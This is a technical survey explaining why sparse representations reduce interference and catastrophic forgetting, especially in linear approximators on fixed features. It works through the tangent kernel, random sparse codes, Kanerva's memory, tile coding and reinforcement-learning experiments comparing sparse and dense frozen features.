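# Sparse representations and interference in continual learning: why they protect linear approximators more than deep networks

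## Interference and the overlap between updates

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's abrupt loss of earlier learning when it trains on new material. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave the classic demonstration in 1989. They taught a small network the 17 single-digit addition problems that include a 1 until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on the 17 that include a 2. Within five learning trials, its accuracy on the first set fell to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network answered none of the old problems correctly.

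*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) points out that a network which loses its first task when it learns two in sequence can master both if the training alternates between them, so a shortage of capacity does not explain the forgetting. Large models forget too. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a language model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 new facts, one after another, and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Ordinary finetuning of all the weights cut the model's score by 89%. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone, cut it by 71%. When the model was given a large bank of memory slots, and training updated only the few slots that each new fact activated unusually strongly, the score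 fell by only 11%. Part of that gap may come from the optimiser, which differed between the methods, but sparse updates still caused less forgetting when all the methods used the same one. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), found a similar pattern in mathematical reasoning, which full finetuning damaged severely and sparse updates damaged little.

Continual learning is the attempt to learn step by step from a stream of data whose distribution changes over time, without overwriting old knowledge. The obstacle is interference, the change in the output for one input caused by an update made for another. Catastrophic forgetting is severe and harmful interference.

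### Features and sparsity

A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Each hidden unit, meaning a unit between the input and the output, takes a weighted sum of the values below it, adds a constant and applies an activation function, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. The activations of the last hidden layer form a vector φ(x), called the features, or representation, of the input x. The layers that produce φ(x) are the encoder. The final layer, the readout, computes a weighted sum of the features, f(x) = w · φ(x).

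Training can change the encoder, the readout weights, or both. If the encoder stays fixed and only the readout weights w change, the model is called a linear approximator because its output is linear in w. The output can still be a nonlinear function of the input x if the encoder is nonlinear.

A representation is sparse when only a few of its features are nonzero for any one input. *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes these sparse activations from sparse connections. A network with all its connections can leave most of its units inactive for each input, and one with most of its connections cut is still likely to activate a large share of its units. Lin and colleagues instead call updates sparse when they change few weights. The hope is that, with sparse activations, inputs that activate different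 units will also change different weights.

### The effect of one update

That hope has a precise form. Suppose the model receives an input z, and its output f(z) is wrong. Let ℓ(z) be the slope of the loss at z, that is, how fast the loss grows as the output rises, and let ∇f(z) be the gradient of the output, a list that holds, for every trainable weight, how much f(z) would change per unit change in that weight. Gradient descent with step size α then moves the weights by

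Δw = −α · ℓ(z) · ∇f(z).

Now take any other input x. To first order, its output changes by the product of its own gradient with the movement of the weights:

Δf(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · Δw = −α · ℓ(z) · [∇f(x) · ∇f(z)].

This approximation's error shrinks with the square of the weight change and is zero for a linear approximator. The formula describes plain gradient descent on one example, so it does not account for momentum or weight decay, which also move weights whose current gradient is zero.

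Neither α nor ℓ(z) depends on x, so which inputs the update disturbs depends only on the bracketed term, the inner product of the two gradients. This inner product is called the tangent kernel, K(x, z). *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the name and proved that the kernel stays constant throughout training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In a network of ordinary width, the kernel depends on the current weights and changes with them. A linear approximator has a constant kernel at any width, because the gradient of its output is φ(x), which training does not alter.

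Dividing by the kernel of the updated input with itself removes the step size and the loss slope from the comparison:

r(x, z) = K(x, z) / K(z, z).

The relative interference is the ratio K(x, z)/K(z, z). If K(z, z) is 4 and K(x, z) is 1, an update that raises the output at z by 0.8 raises the output at x by about 0.2. The ratio can be negative. It can also exceed 1 when the gradient at x is longer than the gradient at z and points in nearly the same direction, in which case the update changes the output at x more than the output at z.

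When an update at one input changes the output f(x) at another input x, the target at x determines whether the change helps or harms. Suppose the update raises f(x). If f(x) was too low, the model improves at x; if it was correct or too high, the model gets worse. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) takes the inner product of the loss gradients at two inputs and splits it into three factors: the slope of the loss at each input and the tangent kernel between them, which measures how strongly the two outputs are coupled. A positive product means that learning one example helps the other, and a negative product means that it hurts. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) calls the first case transfer and the second interference. The paper also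 notes that both require shared weights, so a model that shares none between examples gives up the chance of transfer along with the risk of interference.

### Where the overlap should fall

Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, derive two conditions on the kernel from the formula. K(z, z) must not be zero, or the model cannot correct its error at z. K(x, z) should be zero for every other input x, so that the correction does not change the model's outputs at those inputs.

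A lookup table satisfies both exactly. It gives every possible input its own weight, so it is a linear approximator whose feature vector holds a single 1, in a different position for each input. The inner product of two such vectors is 1 if the inputs are the same and 0 otherwise, so K(z, z) = 1 and the relative interference between any two distinct inputs is zero. A table of sums could learn the twos after the ones without losing any of the ones. But it could not infer new sums from those it had stored. After learning 3 + 4 = 7, it would still hold its initial value for 4 + 3. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton (2019), in *Learning Sparse Representations Incrementally in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that the table needs an entry for every possible observation, which rules it out for inputs such as images.

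The table fails because the second demand is too strong. An update at z generalises when it also changes the output at a similar input x in the same direction and both outputs needed that change. This effect depends on the same kernel as forgetting. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) treats interference as a form of generalisation that makes learning unstable when one input's update has too much influence on the others. Lan and colleagues relax their second demand to allow for generalisation, asking that K(x, z) be close to zero for inputs that are dissimilar to z "in a certain sense". That phrase leaves the measure of similarity undefined. Distance between raw inputs is one candidate, but two inputs can be close together and need different outputs, and the model cannot identify such pairs from the kernel alone.

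A model that meets the relaxed demands is locally elastic, a term from *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (He and Su, 2019). An update changes its output strongly near the updated input and progressively less farther away. He and Su measured this by dividing the output change at another input by the change at the updated input, a ratio that to first order is the size of the relative interference. On two synthetic datasets, they compared the ratio with the distance between points, measured along the surface on which the data lay. The correlations were −0.97 and −0.92 for ReLU networks, so influence fell steadily with distance, but only −0.48 and −0.14 for linear networks of the same size. He and Su attribute the difference to the share of hidden units active at both inputs, which appears in their formula for a two-layer ReLU network with random weights but not in the linear formula.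 *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021) reports that updates begin to affect related inputs more than unrelated ones very early in training, well before accuracy levels off.

He and Su's linear models are linear in the raw input, so their kernel is little more than the inner product of the two inputs, which can be large for points that are far apart. A linear approximator on well-chosen fixed features has a different kernel, so these results do not show that linear approximators in general lack local elasticity. Ordinary deep networks may be locally elastic and still forget. Lan and colleagues found that standard networks are not locally elastic enough to prevent forgetting.

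The total amount of overlap is a poor target, because a continual learner needs updates to overlap where sharing them is useful. Bengio and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and compared the tangent kernel between inputs with the gap between training and test performance. In image classifiers, a larger kernel went with a larger gap, with a correlation above 0.9. In agents that learned to predict future reward by bootstrapping (using their own estimates as training targets), a larger kernel went with a smaller gap, but the relation was weaker. Low overlap in these agents often meant that they had memorised their data.

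### From interference to overlapping activations

Researchers knew before 1989 that new training would disturb old knowledge in a network with shared weights, but they expected the damage to be mild. Van de Ven and colleagues cite a 1986 conjecture by Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier ones. In terms of the formula, this means expecting kernels between unrelated inputs to be small or of mixed sign. McCloskey and Cohen's addition experiments were evidence against this, as were Ratcliff's results in *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (1990). Ratcliff found that networks trained on items in sequence rapidly forgot even well-learned ones, and that more learning did not reliably make them better at telling studied items from new ones.

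French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, claimed that catastrophic forgetting is a direct consequence of overlap between the hidden activation patterns of different inputs, and that reducing the overlap would reduce the forgetting. He placed the lookup table at one extreme, with no overlap and no generalisation, and the ordinary network at the other. Between them he looked for a "semi-distributed" representation, which spreads each input over several units but leaves most units out.

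Two existing systems encouraged French. The first was Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory of 1988. *Episodic looking* (2026), which builds its own sparse hidden layer, credits Kanerva's system with first formalising the idea. In the version French describes, the memory has a million locations and writes each item to about a thousand of them, or 0.1%. Storing new items leaves old ones intact until the memory holds somewhat fewer than 100,000 items, after which the patterns collide and forgetting returns. The second system was John Kruschke's ALCOVE, whose hidden units each respond only to a small region of the input space. French's own proposal, activation sharpening, trains an ordinary network to concentrate its activity in a few hidden units.

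To test the claim, French measured the overlap between two activation patterns by taking the smaller activation at each hidden unit and averaging over the units. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), this gives 0.3. Liu and colleagues later replaced the average with a count of the units that are active for both inputs, which is what "activation overlap" usually means in recent work. For French's two patterns the count is 3 out of 4, since even a faint activation counts in full. Both measures are zero in the most important case, when no unit is active for both inputs.

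French's further suggestion that interference is directly proportional to activation overlap is doubtful as a general law, because interference also depends on the size of the activations and on what the network has already learned. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) followed individual features of synthetic data through a sequence of tasks in a small network. Features that shared their direction in the hidden layer with many others faded mainly if the network represented them weakly. This evidence is indirect, since they compared directions rather than counting active units, and they mixed stored old examples into the new ones throughout training.

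French argued that when a unit's activation is near zero, backpropagation barely changes the weights on the "connections to and from that node", so a new pattern can disturb an old one only through units that are highly active for both. The tangent kernel supports this for the weights from the hidden layer to the output. The gradient of the output with respect to such a weight is the activation of the hidden unit it leaves, so a unit with zero activation contributes nothing. The gradient for a weight leading into the unit contains the slope of the activation function rather than its value, and the slope can be nonzero where the value is zero. This does not matter in a linear approximator, where those weights are fixed. A network that trains all its layers updates them at every step, so it is an open question whether removing the overlap between activations also removes the overlap between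 gradients.

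## How sparse fixed features protect a linear approximator

With a fixed encoder, this question does not arise, because the gradient of the output is the feature vector φ(x) itself. The overlap between two gradients is then just the overlap between two feature vectors, K(x, z) = φ(x) · φ(z), so an update made for z changes the output at x by

Δf(x) = −α · ℓ(z) · [φ(x) · φ(z)].

This is exact for a step of any size because the output is linear in the weights. The kernel also stays fixed, so the effects of successive updates on the output at x add up.

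Take the squared error ½(y − f(z))² as the loss, where y is the target. Then −ℓ(z) is the error y − f(z), and a step size of 1/(φ(z) · φ(z)) removes the whole error in one update. The same update moves the output at x by the error times the relative interference, which is now

r(x, z) = (φ(x) · φ(z)) / (φ(z) · φ(z)).

If no feature is active for both inputs, every product in the numerator is zero and the output at x does not change. Liu and colleagues can therefore equate zero activation overlap with zero interference when only the readout learns. For non-negative features, such as ReLU activations, the numerator is zero only if the inputs share no active feature. If features can be negative, the numerator can also be zero because positive and negative products cancel.

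In *Elephant Neural Networks*, Lan and Mahmood (2023) use the linear formula to explain why sparse representations reduce forgetting. They assume that the feature vector is never entirely zero, which guarantees that the model can correct its error at z. They then argue that, for any other input x, sparsity makes it "very likely" that φ(x) · φ(z) is close to zero. The first step is sound, but the second also requires the active units to differ from input to input. An encoder that sets the same 8 of its 512 units to 1 for every input, and the rest to 0, is very sparse, but the relative interference between any two inputs is 1.

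Reinforcement learning gives a further reason to want a small inner product. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Online Attentive Kernel-Based Temporal Difference Learning*, point out that the learner does not know the true values of other states, so it cannot tell helpful overlaps from harmful ones. They therefore propose driving the inner product towards zero. (Their formula for the change in the loss lacks a minus sign, but this conclusion does not depend on the sign.)

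### Overlap between random codes

Suppose that each input activates k of m units, chosen at random, and that an active unit has the value 1. Let p = k/m be the fraction of units that are active. The inner product of two inputs' features is then the number of active units they share, and dividing it by k gives their relative interference. Each unit active for z has a probability p of being active for an unrelated input x, so the mean relative interference is p.

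The mean alone hides how far individual pairs stray from it. The number of shared units follows the hypergeometric distribution, the one for drawing without replacement, and its variance is k · p · (1 − p)² · m/(m − 1). Dividing by k² gives the variance of the relative interference, (1 − p)²/(m − 1). Adding the square of the mean gives

mean of r² = (1 − p)²/(m − 1) + p² ≈ (1 − p)²/m + p².

The square root of this quantity is a fair measure of the typical overlap. For m = 512 it comes out as follows:

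| Active units (of 512) | Mean relative overlap | Typical relative overlap | Pairs with no shared unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50% | 50% | practically none |
| 64 | 12.5% | 13.1% | 0.01% |
| 23 | 4.5% | 6.2% | 34% |
| 8 | 1.6% | 4.6% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 4.4% | 99.8% |

Reducing the number of active units from 256 to 23 cuts the typical overlap by a factor of eight, while going from 23 to one cuts it by less than a third. The two terms of the formula are about equal when p = 1/√m, so k = √m, which is between 22 and 23 units here. Above that point p² dominates, so halving the number of active units roughly halves the overlap. Below it the other term dominates and stays close to 1/m whatever k is.

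Below √m active units, greater sparsity still changes how interference is spread over pairs of inputs, making it rarer but more severe. With eight active units, 88% of pairs do not interfere, and most of the others share one unit, so 12.5% of a correction made for one input carries over to the other. With one active unit, only one pair in 512 interferes, but the two inputs in that pair share their only active weight, so a correction for one completely overwrites what was learned for the other.

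Better-designed features cannot remove the 1/√m floor on root-mean-square overlap. If the feature vectors of a very large number of inputs are scaled to length one, their mean squared inner product over all pairs is at least about 1/m, however the encoder places them in m dimensions (the Welch bound). A designer can still choose which pairs overlap.

Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, use the same kind of counting to find how often a random pattern would be mistaken for a stored one. Given a pattern with k active units, they count the patterns that share exactly b of them by multiplying the number of ways to choose b units from the k active ones by the number of ways to choose the remaining k − b from the inactive ones. In their simulations, the stored pattern had 24 active units, and sharing 12 counted as a match. For sparse patterns with a fixed number of active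 units, the rate of chance matches fell exponentially as the number of dimensions grew. When half of all units were active, the match rate stayed high at every dimension. The arithmetic predicts this, because each of the 24 units is then active with probability one half, so a random pattern shares 12 or more of them about 58% of the time.

They repeated the exercise with graded values instead of zeros and ones. Chance matches again fell steeply as dimension increased, as long as the values in the two vectors were of similar size. When they scaled up one vector, chance matches became more common, because a single large shared component could be enough to produce a match. Similarly, in a linear approximator, one shared unit with a very large activation can cause more interference than several with small activations.

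All these figures assume the best case, in which every unit is active equally often. Ahmad and Scheinkman found that in a trained layer a few units tend to respond to a large share of the inputs. Their remedy, called boosting, keeps a running average of how often each unit has been among the winners and favours those that have won too rarely. Without such a measure, the layer's nominal size is misleading. If only 64 of the 512 units ever fire, eight active units still make up 1.6% of the layer, but the typical overlap is about 17%, as in a 64-unit code, instead of 4.6%. The other 448 are dead units, which are zero for every input and so do not help separate inputs.

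### The constant part of the overlap

A dense code can have the same typical overlap as the binary code with a single active unit. If each of the 512 features is +1 or −1 at random, every unit is active for every input, but the products in φ(x) · φ(z) are negative as often as positive and largely cancel. The mean relative overlap is zero, and its typical size is 1/√512, or 4.4%.

A code can therefore have many active units without causing strong interference. The half-active binary code interferes strongly because its features are never negative. Two unrelated inputs share about 128 active units, each shared unit adds 1 to the inner product, and nothing subtracts from it. Subtracting the mean activation p from every feature removes this constant part. The typical relative overlap is then 1/√(m − 1) for every k, whether the original code was sparse or dense.

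Sparsity reduces typical interference mainly by shrinking the constant overlap that non-negative features have, which matters in practice because ReLU units produce such features. Sparse codes still have one advantage over signed codes, because most of their overlaps are exactly zero. An update with eight active units changes eight weights and leaves 88% of unrelated outputs unchanged, while an update with random signs changes all 512 weights and shifts nearly every output slightly.

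### Small overlaps add up

An overlap of 1.6% is harmless for a single update, but the interference accumulates. Suppose a model has eight random active units out of 512, and each update raises the output for its own input by one unit. On average, each update also raises the output for an unrelated input by 1/64. After 64 updates, the unrelated output has risen by a full unit, as much as one direct update would have raised it. With 256 active units, the same rise takes only two updates.

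The damage builds up more slowly if the corrections vary in sign, because they partly cancel. The typical disturbance then grows with the square root of the number of updates and reaches one unit after about 470. With random-sign features, the effects partly cancel even when all the corrections have the same sign, and the typical disturbance reaches one unit after 512 updates.

Sparse distributed memory, one of the two systems that encouraged French, shows how much a memory can depend on such cancellation. *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1992) analyses a version with a million storage locations. Each location has a fixed random address of 1,000 bits and a row of counters that start at zero. An incoming address activates every location whose address differs from it in at most 447 bits, which is about 445 locations on average. To store a word, the memory adds 1 to the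 counters at each active location where the word has a 1 and subtracts 1 where it has a 0. To recall the word, it adds up the active locations' counters for each bit and outputs a 1 wherever the sum is positive.

The comparison of addresses is a fixed encoder, and the counters are the readout weights, followed by a threshold. Unlike gradient descent, the learning rule adds the word itself rather than an error, but overlap between addresses affects the result in the same way. Two unrelated addresses share only 0.2 active locations on average. After the memory has stored 10,000 words, though, the sum for one bit of a word contains 445 copies of the right value and about 2,000 stray copies from other words, which would outweigh the right value if they all had the opposite sign. Recall still works if the words are random, as Kanerva assumes, because their bits are as often −1 as +1 and the stray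 copies mostly cancel. By his formula, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only about 53, against a signal of 445.

Kanerva's formula also contains the threshold that appeared with random codes. With M locations, T stored words and an active fraction p, the variance of the noise is

pM · [1 + pT · (1 + p²M)].

The term p²M is the average number of locations that two unrelated addresses share. Once it is well below 1, meaning that far fewer than √M locations are active, activating even fewer barely improves the signal-to-noise ratio. Eventually it lowers the ratio, because too few copies of each word are left. The best fraction is about (2MT)^(−1/3), or 368 active locations for 10,000 words. If the retrieval address contains errors, the best number is somewhat higher, because a larger set of active locations is more likely to include those that hold the word.

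The capacity of just under 100,000 items is calculated for exact retrieval addresses and an error rate of one bit in a thousand. For practical use, Kanerva advises storing far fewer items, between 1% and 5% of the number of locations.

### Tile coding

Random codes describe how unrelated inputs interact. If an encoder gave every input its own random code, related inputs would share no more units than unrelated ones, so the encoder would not be locally elastic. Kanerva's memory does give similar inputs more shared units, but its inputs are long strings of bits. For a few continuous measurements, the standard method is tile coding, also called CMAC after an early model of the cerebellum by James Albus.

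Suppose a robot arm has two joints that can turn all the way round. The input is the pair of joint angles, and the output is the force a motor must apply to hold the arm still. Tile coding builds the features in three steps.

1. Divide the square of all possible angle pairs into a grid of 8 by 8 tiles, each 45 degrees wide. This grid is one tiling, and every position of the arm falls into exactly one of its tiles.
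2. Lay seven more copies of the grid over the first, each shifted a little further, so that the boundaries of the eight tilings are spaced an eighth of a tile apart along each axis. Every position now falls into eight tiles, one from each tiling.
3. Give every tile a feature whose value is 1 if the position lies inside the tile and 0 otherwise. This makes 8 × 64 = 512 features, of which exactly eight are active for any position.

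The output is the sum of the eight active weights. Since φ(z) · φ(z) is always 8, a step size of 1/8 corrects any single error in one update by dividing it equally among those weights. Suppose the model estimates a force of 2 when the correct force is 10. The error is 8, so each active weight rises by 1 and the new estimate is 10.

If one joint turns by 22.5 degrees, half the width of a tile, it crosses a boundary in four of the eight tilings. The new position therefore shares four active tiles with the old one, so its estimate has also risen, by 4. Positions one tile or more away along either axis share no active tiles with the old one, so their estimates have not changed.

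If both joints turn by half a tile, the old and new positions share two tiles on average, but the exact number depends on how the designer shifted the grids. If the shifts are equal along both axes, the number ranges from zero to four from place to place, so learning spreads further along one diagonal than the other. Shifting each grid three times as far along one axis as along the other, and wrapping the shifts around at the tile width, narrows the range to between one and three.

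Like the random code, this tile coding activates 8 of 512 features, and its mean relative overlap across all positions of the arm is also 1/64. Its typical overlap is worse, at about 8.5% compared with 4.6% for the random code. Tile coding is still useful because all of the overlap lies within a square two tiles wide around the updated position, which covers one sixteenth of the input space. An update can strongly affect neighbouring positions within that square, but it leaves the rest of the input space unchanged.

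The model can still learn different values for neighbours that overlap. Suppose two positions share half of their tiles, both start at 0, and their correct outputs are 1 and 0. Correcting the first raises the second to 0.5. Correcting the second then lowers the first to 0.75. Another round leaves the first at about 0.94, and every further round cuts the remaining error to a quarter. In general, each round multiplies the error by the square of the relative interference, which is one half here. The overlap does lasting harm only if the model never returns to the first position, which is the situation continual learning must handle.

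Tile coding can also distinguish positions that are closer together than the width of a tile. The boundaries of the eight tilings together cut each axis into 64 intervals, so the code separates 4,096 small patches with 512 weights. A single grid of these patches would need a weight for each patch and would share nothing between them. However, 512 weights cannot set 4,096 outputs independently.

Other fixed encoders use smooth bumps instead of tiles with sharp edges. In the kernel-based models that Yang and colleagues discuss, each feature measures how close the input is to a stored example, often with a Gaussian curve. These features fade with distance but never reach zero, so the models need an additional mechanism, such as a cut-off, to make their representations sparse.

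### What locality costs

Wider tiles generalise better but protect old estimates less. If the designer adds tilings while keeping the finest resolution fixed, each tile must be wider, and Sherstov and Stone (2005) note in *Function Approximation via Tile Coding* that learning then spreads more broadly.

In the robot arm example, the loss of generalisation slows learning. Each update changes 8 of the 512 weights, so the model needs at least 64 updates to change every weight once. If a load attached to the arm raises the required force by 3 everywhere, the model has to learn the change separately in every region, because updates in one region don't affect predictions more than a tile away.

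A bias, which is a learned constant added to the output, would solve this problem but bring back the constant overlap. It acts as a ninth feature whose value is 1 for every input, so the kernel of an input with itself becomes 9 and the kernel between distant inputs becomes 1. Each correction then moves every other output by at least a ninth of the correction's size. This helps after a uniform change, when correcting about twenty widely separated positions would remove nine tenths of the error everywhere else. When the change affects only one region, it interferes with the outputs at all other positions, so a readout with a bias lacks the exact protection that sparse features alone provide.

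The heaviest cost comes from the number of input dimensions. Eight tilings with eight intervals per dimension require 8 × 8^d features for d dimensions:

| Input dimensions | Features |
|---|---|
| 2 | 512 |
| 4 | 32,768 |
| 6 | about 2.1 million |
| 10 | about 8.6 billion |

Both Liu et al. and Yang et al. cite this growth as a reason to seek other sparse representations. Kanerva's memory avoids it by placing its locations at random in the space instead of on a grid, so the number of locations does not depend on the length of the address. But every bit of the address counts equally toward similarity, whether or not it is relevant to the task. Kanerva notes that using the memory efficiently requires fixed addresses that match the distribution of the data, which the designer may not know in advance.

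Sutton's *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (1996) describes two ways to limit the memory that tile coding needs. One is to leave some dimensions out of some tilings. Sutton did this for the acrobot, a simulated two-link gymnast that swings from a bar and can apply force only at the joint between the links. Its state has four dimensions, and he divided each into six intervals. Of his 48 tilings, 12 used all four dimensions, 12 used three, 12 used two and 12 used one, which made 18,648 tiles in total. If all 48 had used every dimension, there would have been 62,208.

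The saving weakens the separation between distant states. Two acrobot states that agree in one dimension and are far apart in the other three still share 3 of their 48 active tiles (about 6%), one from each tiling that uses only that dimension. States that agree in two dimensions share 8 tiles, and states that agree in three share 18 (37.5%). In the last case, the overlap helps if the remaining dimension has little effect on the correct output and hurts if it has a large effect.

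The second way is hashing, which randomly but consistently assigns a large set of tiles to a much smaller set of weights. Sutton writes that this often reduces the memory needed by large factors with little loss of performance, because only a small part of the state space needs high resolution. Hashing makes the codes of distant inputs resemble the random codes above. If eight active tiles land among 4,096 weights, two inputs that share no tile still have a mean relative overlap of roughly 8/4,096, or 0.2%. That overlap is small for one update, but a learner that keeps visiting new regions will go on changing weights that old regions depend on.

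### Sutton's sparse coarse coding experiments

Sutton's paper responded to a series of failures that Justin Boyan and Andrew Moore had reported a year earlier. They had combined dynamic programming with various function approximators on simple control problems with continuous states. One suspected cause was bootstrapping, which can spread an error from one state to the next. If each update also disturbs distant states, the targets become unreliable.

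Sutton kept the bootstrapping and changed the features. His learner used sarsa, an algorithm that estimates the future reward for each action in each state and corrects that estimate using the estimate for the next state and action. A linear readout computed the estimates from tile-coded features, which he called sparse coarse coding, with a separate set of weights for each action.

Sutton tested it on the three problems that Boyan and Moore had used and reported the results for the two harder ones. In puddle world, an agent crosses a square to reach a goal and is penalized for entering puddles on the way. The learner used 5 tilings of 5 by 5 tiles, so 5 of 125 features were active at a time. In mountain car, the engine is too weak to drive straight up a slope, so the car must first move away from the goal to gather speed. The learner had 10 of 810 features active at a time on this problem.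 Sutton found good and robust performance on all three problems, and the learner also solved the acrobot, a larger task that Boyan and Moore had not tried.

Sutton then tested directly whether bootstrapping was harmful. A parameter λ sets how much the targets depend on actual rewards rather than interim estimates. At λ = 1 the learner uses only actual outcomes and does not bootstrap, as Boyan, Moore and others had suggested. In mountain car and puddle world, performance was best at intermediate values of λ, fell sharply as λ approached 1, and was worst at 1. Sutton shows the same pattern for two other tasks, a random walk and pole balancing. Bootstrapping was evidently not harmful in itself, at least with features of this kind.

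Sutton's experiments show that a linear approximator on sparse, local features can learn control online from its own estimates, but not how much of the success was due to sparsity. Boyan and Moore had mostly used approximators in which every update has global effects. They had also worked offline, with a model of the task and a fixed set of states, while Sutton's agent learned online from the states it visited. Sutton names both the features and the online learning as the most important differences, but he did not run sarsa with dense features on the same tasks, which would have separated their effects.

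## Reinforcement learning with sparse features trained first and then frozen

Sutton's experiments lacked a comparison between sparse and dense features. A researcher can make one by training neural networks in advance to produce each kind, then freezing their encoders and letting only the readout learn. The model remains a linear approximator, but reinforcement learning complicates training because the targets depend on the model's own output.

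### When an update moves its own target

A temporal-difference learner estimates the value V(s) of a state s, which is the total reward still to come. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives a reward R, the learner compares V(s) with the target R + γV(s′), where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. It then changes V(s) by a fraction of the difference, δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s), which is called the temporal-difference error.

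Suppose an agent always moves from state A to state B and from B to the end of the episode. Each step gives a reward of −1 and γ is 1, so the true values are −2 for A and −1 for B. The learner already estimates B correctly but still estimates 0 for A. The target for A is −1 + (−1) = −2, so a full correction sets V(A) to its true value.

If the relative interference between the two states is one half, the same update lowers V(B) by 1, to −2. A supervised learner would lower V(B) by the same amount, but its target for A would stay at −2. The temporal-difference learner's target for A has now fallen to −3, so the next update at A replaces a correct estimate with a wrong one and lowers V(B) again. Repeated updates at A move V(A) towards −4 and V(B) towards −3. At those values the error δ at A is zero, but both estimates are wrong by 2.

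In general, let an update remove a fraction η of the error at s, and let r be the relative interference r(s′, s). The update changes V(s) by ηδ and V(s′) by rηδ, which leaves an error of

δ_new = δ · [1 − η(1 − γr)].

With r = 0, the error shrinks as it would in supervised learning. With γr = 1, repeating the update never shrinks the error, and with γr above 1, the error grows.

Visits to B repair the damage, because the end of the episode gives B a target that contains no estimate. If the agent alternates between A and B, and their feature vectors have equal length, each round cuts the error at A to a quarter. A long episode provides such a target only at its last step, perhaps after hundreds of updates that used estimates. Sparse features can confine the coupling between states to a neighbourhood, so that values further along the path do not change while the learner corrects the nearby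 ones. Successive states remain coupled, because they are often similar and share most of their active units.

The sign of the error also matters, because when two similar states have errors of opposite sign, correcting one makes the other worse. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with two sequences of value estimates, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2. With no rewards and no discounting, every error in both sequences has size 1. The signs alternate in the second sequence, so a correction that spreads to all the states helps only half of them. In their experiments on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, agents did much worse when a large tangent kernel coincided with frequent changes of sign.

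Bengio and colleagues also found evidence that bootstrapping can leave a network with too little sharing. On Atari games, a Q-learning update (one that bootstraps from the best next action) changed the errors at neighbouring time steps less than a tenth as much as an ordinary regression update on a trained agent's values. All the layers of these networks were trained, so their kernels could shrink, whereas a frozen encoder keeps the overlap it starts with.

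Reinforcement learning also adds to the problem because successive observations resemble each other, so the learner may spend a long time in one region, and because the agent's policy changes as it learns, which changes the states it visits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a small example with two rooms, each a 20-by-20 grid, whose best routes run in opposite directions. The agent always knows which room it is in. A third of the way through training, they moved the agent from the first room to the second. A deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates action values with a neural network, could then no longer navigate the first room. A linear learner with separate tile-coded features for each room still could.

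The same paper tested a common remedy, the target network, which is a copy of the model that supplies the targets and stays fixed between periodic refreshes. While the copy is fixed, an update at s cannot change V(s′) in the target, so the term γr drops out of the formula above. On two simple control tasks, agents with target networks showed less interference, measured as the rise in squared temporal-difference error after an update, and their performance fell less from its earlier best. A target network delays the use of damaged estimates as targets, but an update can still damage the current estimates of other states.

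### Sparse and dense features on the same tasks

Le, Kumaraswamy and White (2017), in *Learning Sparse Representations in Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Coding*, tried to replace tile coding with learned features. Sparse coding describes each observation as a weighted sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary and uses those weights as the features. They trained the dictionary both to reconstruct the observations and to predict the values of states. In Mountain Car and Acrobot, 100 learned features gave more accurate value predictions than any of six tile codings, which had up to 4,096 features after hashing. Two of the tile codings did better in Puddle World. Leaving value prediction out of the dictionary's training made the errors about ten times as large, so sparsity alone did not make the features useful. The readout was refitted to all the data collected so far instead of learning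 from one sample at a time, so these experiments did not test interference.

In *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and colleagues let the readout learn online. They first trained networks with two hidden layers, of 32 and 256 ReLU units, to predict values from a large batch of experience generated by fixed policies that explored much of the state space. They then froze the encoder and used the 256 activations of its second layer as features. A new readout, with separate weights for each action, learned to control the agent with Sarsa(0), the version of Sarsa that relies most heavily on bootstrapping. It updated after every step, without a target network or stored experience.

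Liu and colleagues compared a network trained to have sparse activations, a plain network of the same size, and tile coding on Mountain Car, Puddle World, Acrobot and Catcher, a game in which the agent catches falling apples. Tile coding did well on all four tasks, and the sparse network matched it. The plain network did poorly on all of them. In Mountain Car its performance rose and then fell, and in Catcher it learned nothing.

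Liu and colleagues also tried three standard remedies for overfitting, to test whether the penalty that produced the sparse features had helped only by preventing overfitting. An ℓ1 penalty on the weights (the sum of their absolute values) and an ℓ2 penalty (the sum of their squares) helped early in Mountain Car but failed on the other tasks. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, worked only in Puddle World, where its features were also fairly sparse.

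Liu's (2019) thesis, *Sparse Representation Neural Networks for Online Reinforcement Learning*, extends these experiments and gives two further reasons to doubt that the plain features were simply bad. First, the plain network predicted values more accurately during the first stage of training than the sparse network or any of the three alternatives, on every task. Second, the same frozen plain features supported good control in Mountain Car, Puddle World and Acrobot when the readout learned from random batches of stored experience and used a target network. The features could therefore represent good policies, but the readout failed to learn them from a stream of single, correlated samples with moving targets.

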